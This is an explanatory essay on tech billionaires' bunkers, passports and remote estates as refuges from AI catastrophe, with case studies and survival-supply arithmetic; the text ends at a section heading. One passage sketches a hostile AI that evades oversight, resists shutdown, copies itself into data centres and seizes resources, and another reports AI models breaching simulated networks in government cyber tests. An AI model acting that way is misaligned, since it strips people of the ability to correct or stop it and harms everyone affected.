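# Elite bunkers, private refuges and exit plans as protection against AI catastrophe

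## What are private refuges, and which AI catastrophes are they meant to survive?

A private refuge is a place that an individual owns or controls and expects to survive in if the surrounding society fails or turns hostile. It may be a steel room under a lawn, a ranch with its own wells and solar panels, or a house in a country the owner expects to stay calm. People have bought refuges to protect themselves from nuclear war, pandemics, riots and currency collapse. In recent years, people have also bought them out of fear of artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the buyers lead companies that build it. Much of the fear centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the professional network LinkedIn, calls such purchases "apocalypse insurance". According to the BBC's *Tech billionaires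 seem to be doom prepping*, he has claimed that about half of the super-wealthy have this kind of insurance.

Whether a private refuge would protect its owner in an AI catastrophe depends on what the owner has bought and what goes wrong. Both vary more than the word "bunker" suggests.

### Five kinds of protection

The American media theorist Douglas Rushkoff arrived to give a talk on the digital future and met five wealthy men who wanted advice on survival. In WBUR's *Survival of the richest* (2022), he says they asked about Alaska or New Zealand, going underground, buying an island, living at sea and leaving for space. They then spent most of the hour on how to keep control of their guards once their money was worthless. The options they raised cover nearly everything on the market, which falls into five kinds of protection.

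A bunker is a refuge, usually underground, hardened against blast, intrusion or contaminated air. For *Sales of nuclear bunkers are soaring right now*, Mendoza (2024) visited a Texas factory whose shelters cost from $20,000 to millions of dollars, with an average of $500,000. One Californian family had a bunker with beds for about 25 people, two kitchens and its own energy source. Hardening a bunker against one danger does not mean it will protect against another. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment for the Senate, distinguishes blast shelters, which withstand a pressure wave of about 10 pounds per square inch or more, from fallout shelters, which keep out radioactive dust but offer little resistance to blast. An underground railway station without special provision for water and ventilation would make a good blast shelter but a poor fallout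 shelter.

A remote estate is meant to protect its owner through distance instead of concrete walls. The owner buys land far from any city, with water, power and ideally farmland, on the theory that trouble starts where many people live. An estate can support people for longer than a stocked cellar because it can grow food, but it needs labour and is visible from the air.

An exit plan is an arrangement for leaving a country in trouble, such as a second passport, a foreign home or an aircraft on standby. Its core is usually a legal protection, foreign residence or citizenship. New Zealand is the favourite destination, and Harrison Dupré (2025), in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, says the investor Peter Thiel is among those who hold its passport. A passport is useful only while some government honours it, so this protection assumes that the trouble is local.

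A private security force is the armed staff who guard the owner and the property. Rushkoff's five men had recognized that these guards might have no reason to keep obeying the owner once money and law lost their power (the guard problem).

Settlement off Earth, usually on Mars, is the only kind of private refuge that nobody can buy yet. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of what such a settlement would need, points out that a base that depends on regular deliveries from Earth can do science or sell services, but is not thereby a refuge from a collapse on Earth. A colony would also have to be finished before the catastrophe to prevent any of the loss.

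Owners combine these protections. For example, a jet takes the family to a guarded foreign estate with a bunker under it. Each addition covers a gap in the others but is also one more thing that has to work in an emergency.

### From fallout shelters to missile-silo condominiums

The American private market for bunkers grew out of the government's decision not to build shelters for the whole population. The geographer Bradley Garrett explains in 99% Invisible's *The Doom Boom* that Switzerland did so, while the Eisenhower administration found the cost astronomical and secretly built bunkers for politicians and their aides. President Kennedy then urged citizens to prepare for themselves, including in a 1961 letter in *Life* magazine that *To the End of the World* (Lemley and Ross, 2003) describes as chilling, and contractors rushed to dig shelters in back gardens. In the 1970s the fear shifted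 from nuclear war to economic collapse. Inflation and the devaluation of the dollar led a number of mostly conservative and libertarian writers to recommend self-sufficient, easily defended rural "retreats" where a family could wait out a collapse. Kurt Saxon, who started a survival newsletter in 1975, warned of "killer caravans" of looters from the cities. Mel Tappan, who recommended south-western Oregon, later complained that too many doctors and lawyers had moved there and not enough plumbers, electricians or carpenters. When the Cold War ended, householders demolished many of their shelters and governments put theirs up for sale. One buyer, the former defence contractor Larry Hall, turned a Kansas missile silo into Survival Condo, which has 15 underground storeys, a swimming pool, a climbing wall and a bar, and where half a floor was priced at $1.5 million.

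A large part of the bunker market serves ordinary buyers, according to BBC Science Focus' *Here are the new luxury (and very weird) doomsday bunkers*. Garrett watched working-class families move into bare concrete munitions stores in South Dakota that had cost them $25,000 each. The market is small, and Mendoza cites a forecast that US sales of bomb and fallout shelters will grow from $137 million in 2023 to $175 million by 2030.

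The danger that buyers have in mind has changed most. Garrett observes that Cold War families feared a particular event, whereas people now are "just generally anxious about everything", including AI. That makes a refuge much harder to design. Fallout decays, so Cold War builders could plan for a definite stay, usually 14 days. Smithsonian Magazine's *The New Hot Item on the Housing Market* lists shelters sold as protection against comet strikes, supervolcanoes, cyberterrorism and global economic collapse, and no single length of stay would suit all of these.

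### Four AI catastrophes, and what still works after each

"AI catastrophe" covers at least four different events, and a refuge that helps in one may be useless in another.

The mildest of these catastrophes is mass unemployment with unrest. For example, AI systems might take over most of a city's office work within three years, and then much of its driving and warehouse work, leaving a third of adults without wages. Crowds might block the roads to a data centre and gather outside its owner's house, while the shops stay open and the courts still sit. Economists disagree about whether anything like this will happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the argument that wages and employment could fall significantly if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. It also cites national studies from Denmark and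 the United States that found no effect on overall employment, and others that found falling demand for younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. The step from lost jobs to disorder is more speculative, though Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan, predicted "civil unrest" in 2026 unless governments and companies soften the effects of job losses, Computer Weekly reported.

A power seizure happens when a person, company, state or small group uses AI to take control of one or more countries without lawful consent. For example, a president who has lost an election could refuse to leave office. In the past, thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers would have had to go along with it. If AI systems read the messages, ran the ministries and steered the drones, a few dozen loyal people could be enough, and ordinary services such as trains could keep running.

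Infrastructure collapse is a long and widespread failure of power, water, communications, payments and supply chains. For example, an attacker could use AI to find flaws in the software that controls power stations and exploit them in several countries at once. Card payments would stop within hours, water pumps would stop when their backup fuel ran out, and supermarkets would empty within days. AI systems can discover software vulnerabilities that criminals can exploit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, but using such flaws to black out a continent for months would require much more than finding them.

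A hostile AI is a system outside human control whose actions kill or disempower people, whether as an aim or as a side effect. For example, a system that nobody can switch off might copy itself into data centres around the world, earn money, hire contractors and take over land and electricity for projects that no person chose. Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, gives three conditions for losing control in this way: systems learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. ASIS International's own summary adds that regaining control could be expensive or even impossible, and that some experts consider the scenario implausible while others think it likely enough to take seriously.

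The four differ in what an owner could still count on afterwards:

| Catastrophe | Markets | Law | Power grid | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment with unrest | Working | Working, under strain | Working | Intact |
| Power seizure | Working, on the new rulers' terms | A tool of the new rulers | Working | In very few hands |
| Infrastructure collapse | Mostly barter | On paper, with little enforcement | Down | Intact but scattered |
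| Hostile AI | Unknown | No force against the AI | Possibly working, for the AI | Lost |

How much wealth protects its owner varies by row. In the first, a rich owner may well get richer, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that AI could shift earnings from workers to the shareholders of firms that develop or use it. Guards still work for pay, and the police still respond to calls. In an infrastructure collapse, money buys nothing, so a salary no longer gives guards a reason to protect the owner. After a power seizure, a working grid can help the new rulers find the owner, because it powers the cameras and the land registry that lists the estate.

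The rows also differ in whether the owner faces an adversary. Unlike fallout or a blackout, a new regime or a hostile AI might search for the owner and respond to whatever defences it met. The catastrophes can also occur together. A group seizing power might black out a region on purpose, and an owner who had prepared only for the blackout would not be prepared for the group.

### The six-condition test

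When the Office of Technology Assessment assessed civil defence, it found that shelter could save lives but did not think shelter was enough. People also had to be in the right place, which nobody could reliably predict, with food, water, medical supplies, sanitation and security against other people. Afterwards they needed enough supplies and organisation to survive until production recovered. For a private owner facing an AI catastrophe, these requirements become six conditions, and the refuge protects its owner only if all of them hold.

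1. There is warning. In 2018 a false alert told everyone in Hawaii that a missile was on its way. For 40 minutes, Mendoza writes, drivers blocked tunnels and families huddled in bathrooms, with no clear idea of what "seek immediate shelter" meant. An AI catastrophe might give years of notice, or none that anyone recognises in time.
2. The owner can get there. New Zealand is more than ten hours by air from California, and the flight needs a pilot, fuel and open airspace.
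3. The place keeps the harm out. Thick walls and filters stop fallout. They do nothing against a court order that freezes a bank account.
4. Supplies last as long as the danger does. Fallout stays dangerous for between a few days and several weeks, by the Office of Technology Assessment's estimate. A power seizure has no end date.
5. The owner keeps control of the place, against guards, neighbours and officials, and against anyone who can get into the software that runs the doors.
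6. There is a tolerable world to come back to. After a nuclear war, the Office of Technology Assessment expected, survivors would be racing to produce as much as they used up before stocks ran out. Garrett found that people with bunkers could describe the shelter, the disaster and even the relief of no longer having to go to work. When he asked what kind of society they would build next, the conversation often stalled.

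The chances multiply. Let p₁ be the chance of warning given that the catastrophe happens, p₂ the chance of getting there given warning, and so on, each figure assuming that the earlier conditions have held. The chance that the refuge works is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

With all six figures at 80%, which seems realistic for a well-prepared owner, P is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% each it is 53%, and at 95% it is 74%. One weak condition lowers the total sharply. Five at 95% and one at 20% give about 15%. Perfecting one of the strong conditions would raise that only to 16%, while doubling the weak one would double it. An owner whose main problem is the guards therefore gains little from a thicker door. Living at the refuge all year helps more, since it largely takes care of the first two conditions and would raise the 26% in the first example to about 41%.

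These percentages are illustrative, since there has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate them. The test also simplifies, because a refuge that fails after a year has still protected its occupants for that year.

The conditions may also be correlated. Multiplying their probabilities is exact when each figure already takes the earlier conditions into account. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* does this for space settlements, multiplying the chance of a catastrophe on Earth by the chance that the settlement survives *given* that catastrophe, which avoids assuming that the two are independent. But people tend to estimate each condition on its own. With six separate estimates of 80%, the refuge could work in as many as 80% of cases, if the same scenarios defeat all six conditions, or in none, if the conditions fail in different scenarios that together cover every case.

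The conditions a refuge depends on can fail together. A sudden blackout could ground the aircraft, cut off supplies and unsettle the guards all at once. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. A security force large enough to hold off a crowd is also large enough to take the refuge from its owner, and a more remote estate is harder to reach in time.

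## What have technology billionaires actually built, bought and said?

Few people outside a billionaire's circle know what his refuge consists of, and the evidence varies widely in quality. Plans filed with a county show what an owner means to build, but seldom why. Owners know why, but they have reasons to make a refuge sound ordinary. Construction workers who talk anonymously may have seen only part of a site. Neighbours and shelter companies are mostly guessing. Press stories tend to mix these sources without distinguishing them, which makes the preparations look more alike, and more concerned with AI, than they are.

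### Mark Zuckerberg

The best-documented refuge belongs to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's owner, Meta. He began buying land on the Hawaiian island of Kauai in 2014. Guthrie Scrimgeour, then a local reporter, kept meeting estate workers who had signed nondisclosure agreements, so he filed a public records request to find out what they were building, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Investigative reporter delves into Mark Zuckerberg's land holdings on Kauaʻi* (2025).

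*Wired* published the results in December 2023. According to a summary in Fortune (2024), the plans showed more than a dozen buildings with at least 30 bedrooms, including two mansions with a total of 57,000 square feet of floor space. A tunnel joins the mansions and branches off to an underground shelter with a living space, a mechanical room and an escape hatch. The shelter covers about 5,000 square feet, less than a tenth of the mansions' area. In July 2025 Scrimgeour reported in *Wired* that Zuckerberg had bought almost 1,000 more acres, which brought the estate to more than 2,300 acres, according to Fortune (2026). The estimated cost had risen from $270 million to over $300 million, close to Kauai's entire operating budget for the 2024 fiscal year.

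In December 2024, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Mark Zuckerberg whether the underground structure at his Hawaii compound was a doomsday bunker. He said no, it was "just like a little shelter" and "like a basement", according to Smith (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure in his secret Hawaii compound*. HuffPost's *Mark Zuckerberg Downplays 'Doomsday Bunker' In Hawaii As A 'Little Shelter'* adds that he called it a "hurricane shelter or whatever". He complained that people had blown it out of proportion, as if the whole ranch were a bunker, and said he used the land to raise cattle.

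Workers whom *Wired* did not name gave the more dramatic descriptions, speculating about "some sort of postapocalyptic bunker" or even "a vast underground city". Zuckerberg's team had hired separate crews for separate parts of the site and forbidden them to discuss their work with one another, which encouraged speculation but left the workers poorly placed to know what was being built.

An underground room with a blast-resistant door is a bunker, whatever its owner calls it, but it is unclear what he expects to shelter from. The hurricane explanation is reasonable, since Hurricane Iniki wrecked much of Kauai in 1992. A heavy door stops flying debris, and a second exit helps if wreckage blocks the first. Large stocks of food would suggest preparation for a longer emergency than a storm, but press accounts disagree about what the supplies are for. HuffPost says that the planning documents describe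 energy and food supplies for the whole compound, while Smith and the BBC say the supplies are for the shelter. Many cattle ranches could feed themselves for a while, but the risk of storms would less easily explain a sealed room with its own food supply.

Zuckerberg's other supposed bunker is in Palo Alto, California, where he has spent about $110 million on 11 properties in one neighbourhood and has apparently added 7,000 square feet of underground space. The BBC, citing the *New York Times*, notes that the building permits refer to basements, while some neighbours speak of a bunker or a billionaire's bat cave. His dispute with the city was about planning rules. According to Fortune (2025), Palo Alto turned down his application and he then did similar work piece by piece, which led the city council and some residents to accuse him of exploiting zoning loopholes. Digging down is a common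 way to gain space where land is this expensive, and a suburban street in the middle of Silicon Valley is an odd location for a refuge from societal collapse.

### Peter Thiel

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the data-analysis company Palantir, relies more on exit plans than on bunkers. Thiel was born in Germany and is a naturalised American. He became a New Zealand citizen in 2011, but the public learned of it only in January 2017, according to Fox News' *Tech billionaires reportedly stock up on 'apocalypse insurance'* (2017). He also owns property there, though conservationists' objections helped stop his plan for a bunker-like lodge. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that he had also applied for Maltese citizenship.

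The passport and the land are documented, but Thiel's reasons for acquiring them are less certain. Harrison Dupré writes that Thiel intends to flee to New Zealand if society collapses. The best-known evidence for this comes from his friend Sam Altman, who now runs the AI company OpenAI. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that if a pandemic struck, his backup plan was to fly with Thiel to Thiel's house there. Malta fits a plan to escape catastrophe rather badly, because it is one of the most crowded countries in Europe and imports most of its food. But its passport gives the holder the right to live and work anywhere in the European Union, which makes it more useful against a hostile government or a tax bill than against a nuclear war.

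A clearer link to AI appeared in May 2026, when the *New York Times* reported that Thiel had moved to Buenos Aires and had land across the river in Uruguay. It gave tax, nuclear war and runaway AI as motives. No other report ties a billionaire's change of residence so directly to fear of AI. All three motives are reasons for the same move, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed. Lower taxes would save Thiel money every year even without a catastrophe, so he might have moved for that reason alone.

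### Sam Altman

Almost everything known about Altman's preparations comes from what he has said himself. In 2016 he was president of Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, and had recently co-founded OpenAI. He told *The New Yorker* that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli army gas masks and a large piece of land he could fly to at Big Sur, on the Californian coast.

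AI was among the dangers on his mind. Just before listing his supplies, he said his friends imagined the world ending through an engineered virus, AI that attacks people, or nuclear war over scarce resources. The supplies are better suited to a virus or nuclear war than to an AI attack. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, and antibiotics and gas masks are standard items for an epidemic or a chemical attack. His plan to join Thiel in New Zealand was for a pandemic.

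In 2025 Altman said that he had reinforced basements, this time while talking about war. He has also said that a shelter would not help against AGI. Harrison Dupré still presents Altman's guns, gold and property as resources for an "AI-inflicted armageddon", treating one of the three dangers he mentioned in 2016 as the purpose of the whole stockpile.

### Ilya Sutskever

In the summer of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," according to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. This is the line journalists quote most often to show that AI researchers fear their own work. Hao reports that the shelter would be for the company's top scientists, although the BBC notes that it is unclear who Sutskever meant by "we".

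In Hao's account, Sutskever's remark about a bunker came from a worry about governments, though people usually take it to mean that the scientists would be hiding from the AI. He expected AGI to be so powerful that states would want it, and the people who knew how to build it would need protection. The danger he described is close to a power seizure or a war between states, and a guarded underground site makes more sense against kidnappers or missiles than against software.

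There is also no sign that anyone built the bunker. Only Sutskever is reported to have raised the idea, at a meeting, and it is good evidence of what he feared in 2023. He left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs another AI company, Safe Superintelligence.

### Steve Huffman and the survivalists of 2017

Much of what people believe about Silicon Valley's preparations comes from one article, "Survival of the Richest", which Evan Osnos published in *The New Yorker* in January 2017. In Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*, Osnos said that the head of a technology company, who happened to be sitting next to him on a flight, told him to look into survivalism and warned that he would find little about it in public. Osnos then looked for people who were preparing and interviewed them. His interviews are good evidence of what such people think, but they cannot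 show how common they are.

Steve Huffman, co-founder and chief executive of the discussion site Reddit, said in an interview that he had laser eye surgery in 2015 because he thought glasses or contact lenses would be a liability after a disaster. He also had food, guns, ammunition and a couple of motorcycles for getting out of town. He had no bunker and planned to "hole up in my house for some amount of time", according to Business Insider's *Silicon Valley billionaires are preparing for the apocalypse*. He worried about a temporary collapse of government, whatever the cause.

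Some of the others fit the stereotype even less. Antonio García Martínez, a former product manager at Facebook, responded to the bitterness of the 2016 presidential campaign by buying five wooded acres on an island in the Pacific Northwest and equipping them with generators, solar panels and thousands of rounds of ammunition. Marvin Liao, a former Yahoo executive, took archery lessons. The only one of these men who said he had his own bunker was the head of an investment firm, who did not give his name. His underground shelter had an air-filtration system, and he kept a helicopter fuelled.

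Most of these people were probably not billionaires, though headlines called them that. Fresh Air put Reddit's value at about $600 million at the time, so a share of it could not have made Huffman a billionaire. The article described a habit among well-off people in technology and finance, and an ordinary well-paid professional could have afforded most of the preparations in it.

Osnos did find that people in the industry feared AI. They expected driverless lorries and similar inventions to put many people out of work, and they thought the unemployed might turn on those responsible. Of the four AI catastrophes, these executives were preparing for mass unemployment with unrest. Max Levchin, another co-founder of PayPal, summed up the fear as "the pitchforks". He disliked the trend, and when acquaintances told him about their plans for the apocalypse, he asked how much they had given to their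 local homeless shelter. A second worry was that modern systems depend on one another. One chief executive pointed out that the food in shops depends on satellite navigation, which depends partly on the internet, which depends on the system that translates website names into addresses. This is a fear of infrastructure collapse, which could happen without AI.

### Where "half of all billionaires" comes from

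The claim that about half of the super-wealthy have "apocalypse insurance" comes from the same article. Osnos asked Reid Hoffman about his fellow Silicon Valley billionaires, and Hoffman guessed that "fifty-plus percent" had some kind of hideaway. Hoffman likened the choice to buying a vacation home that also served as a "safety blanket for this thing that scares me". Most later accounts leave out this comparison, but *THE BUNKER CLASS* (Stacy, 2026), a newsletter essay otherwise alarmed in tone, includes it.

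Most billionaires own several houses, many of them in remote and pleasant places. If a ranch in Montana counts as apocalypse insurance because its owner once thought it would be a good place to sit out a riot, Hoffman's figure of 50 per cent is not surprising and might even be low. Hoffman named nobody and did not explain how he reached the figure. The phrase "apocalypse insurance" came from a friend, who used it in a question when Hoffman mentioned visiting New Zealand.

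As others repeated it over the next decade, the guess about holiday homes in one industry became a statistic about bunkers and the rich, though none of them had gathered new information. Business Insider gave "like an underground bunker" as an example of the insurance, and *What tech's survivalist billionaires should be doing instead*, from the Swiss business school IMD, did much the same. In the transcript of *Why Are Silicon Valley's Utopians Prepping for Collapse?*, the podcast host Gil Duran says that half of Hoffman's peers have invested in "some kind of doomsday bunker preparation kit". By 2025 the BBC had widened the group from Silicon Valley's billionaires to the super-wealthy in general.

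There is no good evidence that Hoffman himself owns a refuge. In *Meet the biggest tech billionaire you've never heard of*, Usborne writes that Hoffman could have a luxury doomsday bunker but "wants none of it", though this is Usborne's judgement and not a statement by Hoffman. In December 2024, Fortune reported that Hoffman might leave the United States after Donald Trump's election victory. Such a move would be an exit plan with a political motive.

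### The press reports of late 2026

Two German publications returned to the subject at the end of 2026, when public worry about AI was much greater than in 2017, but most of what they reported was old. According to Life.ru's summary, *Бункеры за миллионы, золото и билет на Марс* (2026), *Bild*'s article of early December described Zuckerberg's estate, Altman's supplies from the 2016 interview, the plan to join Thiel in New Zealand, and Hoffman's estimate, which it did not date. The article added Elon Musk's plans for Mars and a firm called SAFE that builds fortified homes for rich clients.

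*Der Spiegel* had covered much of the same ground a week earlier. The Russian business outlet RBC introduced its summary of that article, *Spiegel рассказал, как «князья ИИ» готовятся к концу света* (2026), by saying that Altman *is* stocking up on weapons, gold and medicines. Altman's remark was ten years old and predated ChatGPT by six years, but the present tense would naturally lead a reader to conclude that he had looked at OpenAI's latest models and started buying guns.

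Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* (2026) reports, citing *Der Spiegel*, that AI developers have been modelling the effects of large technological failures, including a cyberattack that would paralyse the financial system, the internet, power stations and water supplies all at once. This shows that the companies take infrastructure collapse seriously. But banks and hospitals also plan for blackouts, and the modelling does not show whether the companies' executives have private refuges.

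### Has anyone counted?

Nobody seems to have properly counted billionaires' refuges, and the numbers in circulation come mostly from people who sell shelters. Ron Hubbard, the head of Atlas Survival Shelters, said that news of Zuckerberg's shelter had "caused a buying frenzy", but gave no sales figures to check this against. Robert Vicino, the founder of the rival firm Vivos, told *The Hollywood Reporter* in 2016 that Bill Gates had huge shelters under every one of his homes. HuffPost attributes that claim to Vicino. In Smith's article, which cites the *New York Post*, the claim is only "rumored", and readers can't tell that it matches a shelter seller's story.

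The few firmer figures are small or describe buyers who aren't billionaires. Larry Hall, who converted the Kansas missile silo, told Osnos that he had sold every unit except his own, but the building can support only 75 people. Fortitude Ranch, a survival community in West Virginia, charges between $2,000 and $20,000 to join, according to RTÉ, which suggests it is aimed at less wealthy buyers. At the Texas factory's average price of $500,000, the $137 million of US shelter sales in 2023 that Mendoza cites would come to about 270 shelters. That is only a rough guide, because the sales figure may leave out owners who hire ordinary contractors to build an underground room.

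Better research could only partly close the gap. Someone could search the building permits for every property that a list of billionaires is known to own. But the permits would probably use the terms "basement" or "storm shelter", as Zuckerberg's do, so the researcher would still have to guess at motives. The search could also easily miss homes held through companies or trusts.

### Other reasons to build, and how often AI is one

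Buying a refuge is weak evidence of how likely the owner thinks a catastrophe is. Yishan Wong, a former head of Reddit, told Osnos that technology executives did not necessarily expect a collapse, but saw it as a remote event with a terrible downside that they could insure against with a fraction of their wealth. Rough arithmetic supports him. If someone worth $10 billion spends $10 million, or 0.1 per cent of the fortune, on a refuge that would save half of what they stand to lose, the purchase is worth its price when the chance of ever needing it is above 0.2 per cent. An owner who puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent could therefore still sensibly buy one.

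Many refuges are also useful without a catastrophe. Rich and famous people want privacy and have reason to worry about intruders, which would explain the walls, cameras and strict confidentiality agreements. RTÉ describes much ordinary preparation in the United States as common sense, given how often hurricanes, wildfires and earthquakes occur there. A foreign home can lower its owner's taxes or offer a way out of a country whose politics the owner dislikes. NZEDGE's *Inside the Billionaire Doomsday Business Plan* quotes a luxury estate agent who said that none of his clients claimed to be preparing for the end of the world. Clients who were preparing for it might not have told him.

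Status and imitation probably play a part too. Hoffman described hints about New Zealand as a "wink, wink" among insiders that led, after a "Masonic handshake", to offers of old missile silos. Vicino says that wealthy people saw Zuckerberg's shelter and wondered whether he knew something they did not. Vicino profits when people think this, but his account is believable. If billionaires buy refuges partly because other billionaires have them, the purchases are not independent signs that insiders expect a disaster. They could all trace back to a few early buyers who had no special knowledge.

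AI is a documented motive for three of the six people whose plans the press discusses most, but none of the six has publicly said that he built a refuge specifically to survive a hostile AI. The *New York Times* reported AI as one of Thiel's motives, alongside tax and nuclear war. Altman named AI as one of three dangers in 2016, but his later remark about basements concerned war. Sutskever wanted a bunker because of AGI, but its purpose was to protect scientists from governments, and he is not known to have built one. Of the other three, Zuckerberg speaks of hurricanes, Huffman spoke of a breakdown of government, and Hoffman was describing other people's fears.

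## How long could a refuge keep people alive if infrastructure collapsed?

Bunkers and remote estates are better suited to infrastructure collapse than to any other AI catastrophe, because nobody is necessarily looking for the owner and the refuge only has to replace services that have stopped. The fourth of the six conditions is that it can do so for long enough. Arithmetic is a fairly reliable guide for the first weeks and months. For longer periods, the best evidence comes from a sealed greenhouse in Arizona and from studies of whole islands.

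### How AI could cause a collapse

AI systems became much better at breaking into computer networks during 2026. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards.

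Zero Energy simulates a company's computers, so breaking into it would not cut off electricity. The institute's Cooling Tower simulation is closer to an attack on infrastructure because it includes an industrial control system, which is software that operates physical machinery. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

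Blacking out a continent for months would be much harder. Utilities use different equipment, so an attacker would need separate plans for many of them and would have to strike them at about the same time. The attack would also have to break machinery, since operators can restart a plant that has only been switched off. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which places could best withstand a global catastrophe, notes that operators in Ukraine went back to manual control when Russian cyberattacks disrupted the digital parts of the grid. It adds that more modern grids are less likely to have that option. Large transformers are a particular weakness because utilities often wait years for a new one.

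A blackout of days or weeks therefore seems much more likely than one of years. But forecasts in this area have quickly become outdated. In November 2025, the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. New models then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

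### What 20 people use up

Suppose 20 people shelter in 5,000 square feet, the size of Mark Zuckerberg's underground shelter on Kauai. With an eight-foot ceiling, the space holds about 1,130 cubic metres of air.

If the occupants seal it, for example against smoke or a chemical leak, air becomes the first problem. A resting adult breathes out roughly 15 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. The time until the gas reaches a given level is

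t = V × (c − c₀) / (N × g)

where V is the volume of air, c is the level in question, c₀ is the 0.04% already in outside air, N is the number of people and g is the amount that each breathes out per hour. For a level of 1%, that is 1,130 × 0.0096 / (20 × 0.015), or about 36 hours. Most people can tolerate 1%, though some feel drowsy. The level reaches 3% in just under five days, and by then people have headaches and breathe hard. Oxygen is a slower problem. At that point it would still make up about 17.5% of the air, which is like being at an altitude of 1,500 metres.

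A sealed shelter needs scrubbers, which remove carbon dioxide chemically, and eventually a supply of oxygen. Filtered outside air replaces both. A flow of 31 cubic metres an hour, less than a small bathroom fan moves, would hold carbon dioxide at 1%. Removing heat takes far more air. The occupants together give off about 2 kilowatts of heat and their electrical equipment adds more, so the shelter might need around 2,000 cubic metres an hour even when the air outside is 10°C cooler. After a simple blackout, the outside air is still breathable, so the occupants can open the door.

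If a refuge drew a steady 5 kilowatts for fans, pumps, refrigerators, lights and radios, about as much as four average American homes, it would use 43,800 kilowatt-hours a year. A diesel generator burns about 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour, so it would need roughly 13,000 litres of fuel for the year.

The table adds food and water, assuming each person eats 2,300 kilocalories a day of dry foods such as rice and beans, and uses 15 litres of water a day for drinking, cooking and basic washing.

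| Supply for 20 people | Use per day | Weight for a year | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 300 litres | 110 tonnes | The pump breaks or sewage reaches the well |
| Diesel | 36 litres | 11 tonnes | The fuel degrades or the generator wears out |
| Dry food | 13 kg | 4.7 tonnes | Damp, mice, missing vitamins |
| Carbon dioxide absorber (lithium hydroxide), only if sealed | 14 kg | 5 tonnes | The stock runs out |
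| Oxygen, only if sealed | 11 kg | 4 tonnes | Tanks leak or feed a fire |

Water is by far the heaviest item. Even if people used it only for drinking and cooking, at about 4 litres each per day, a year's supply for 20 people would weigh 29 tonnes.

Which supply runs out first depends on what the owner has stored. Suppose a shelter has a 10,000-litre water tank, a 4,000-litre diesel tank and a year of food. If the occupants seal it without scrubbers, breathable air lasts only days. With filtered air, water runs out first, after about 33 days.

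A well removes that limit on water and uses very little energy. An ordinary electric pump needs about 0.2 kilowatt-hours to lift 300 litres from a depth of 100 metres, out of the 120 that the shelter uses in a day, so a spare pump is a better purchase than a bigger fuel tank.

The diesel then lasts for about 16 weeks. In a sunny place, about 30 kilowatts of solar panels would replace it, with batteries for nights and cloudy days. The panels would cover about 150 square metres and have to be outside the bunker, where they are exposed to hail and theft.

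Even with reliable air, water and power, a refuge's stored food runs out after a year. A hectare of wheat yielding 3 tonnes feeds about 12 people, so 20 people need about 1.7 hectares, or twice that if yields halve without fertiliser and pesticides. Jehn and colleagues report that farms already using few such inputs should maintain their yields after an infrastructure collapse. Zuckerberg's ranch is several hundred times larger than 20 people would need, but someone has to know how to farm it, and the first harvest has to come in before the stored food is gone.

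Medicines and spare parts weigh very little by comparison, but they are harder to plan for because the owner has to guess years in advance which illnesses people will get and which parts will break.

### Survival Condo

The best-documented private attempt to meet these needs is Survival Condo, the converted missile silo in Kansas. Larry Hall bought the silo for $300,000 in 2008 and finished the conversion by 2012 at a cost of about $20 million, or about $267,000 for each of its 75 places. The building filters its water by reverse osmosis, has equipment to remove volcanic ash from the air, and contains small apartments for maintenance and medical staff.

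One common figure for the building's food supply is three years, but Evan Osnos wrote in *The New Yorker* in 2017 that it had enough food and fuel for five. Three years of dry food for 75 people would weigh about 53 tonnes. If only 20 people arrived, the same stock would last 11 years.

Hall also told Osnos that fish tanks, vegetables grown under lamps and renewable power could keep the place going indefinitely. That is very optimistic. One person's daily food contains about 2.7 kilowatt-hours of energy. Even if the plants turned 2% of the lamps' electricity into edible calories, a good result, feeding one person would take about 130 kilowatt-hours a day, more than the whole 20-person shelter uses in the example above. The fish and vegetables would add vitamins and variety, but most of the food would still come from storage.

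Nobody seems to have tested whether the building can support full occupancy for months. None of the owners was living there in 2020, during the pandemic.

### The Pentagon's 90 days

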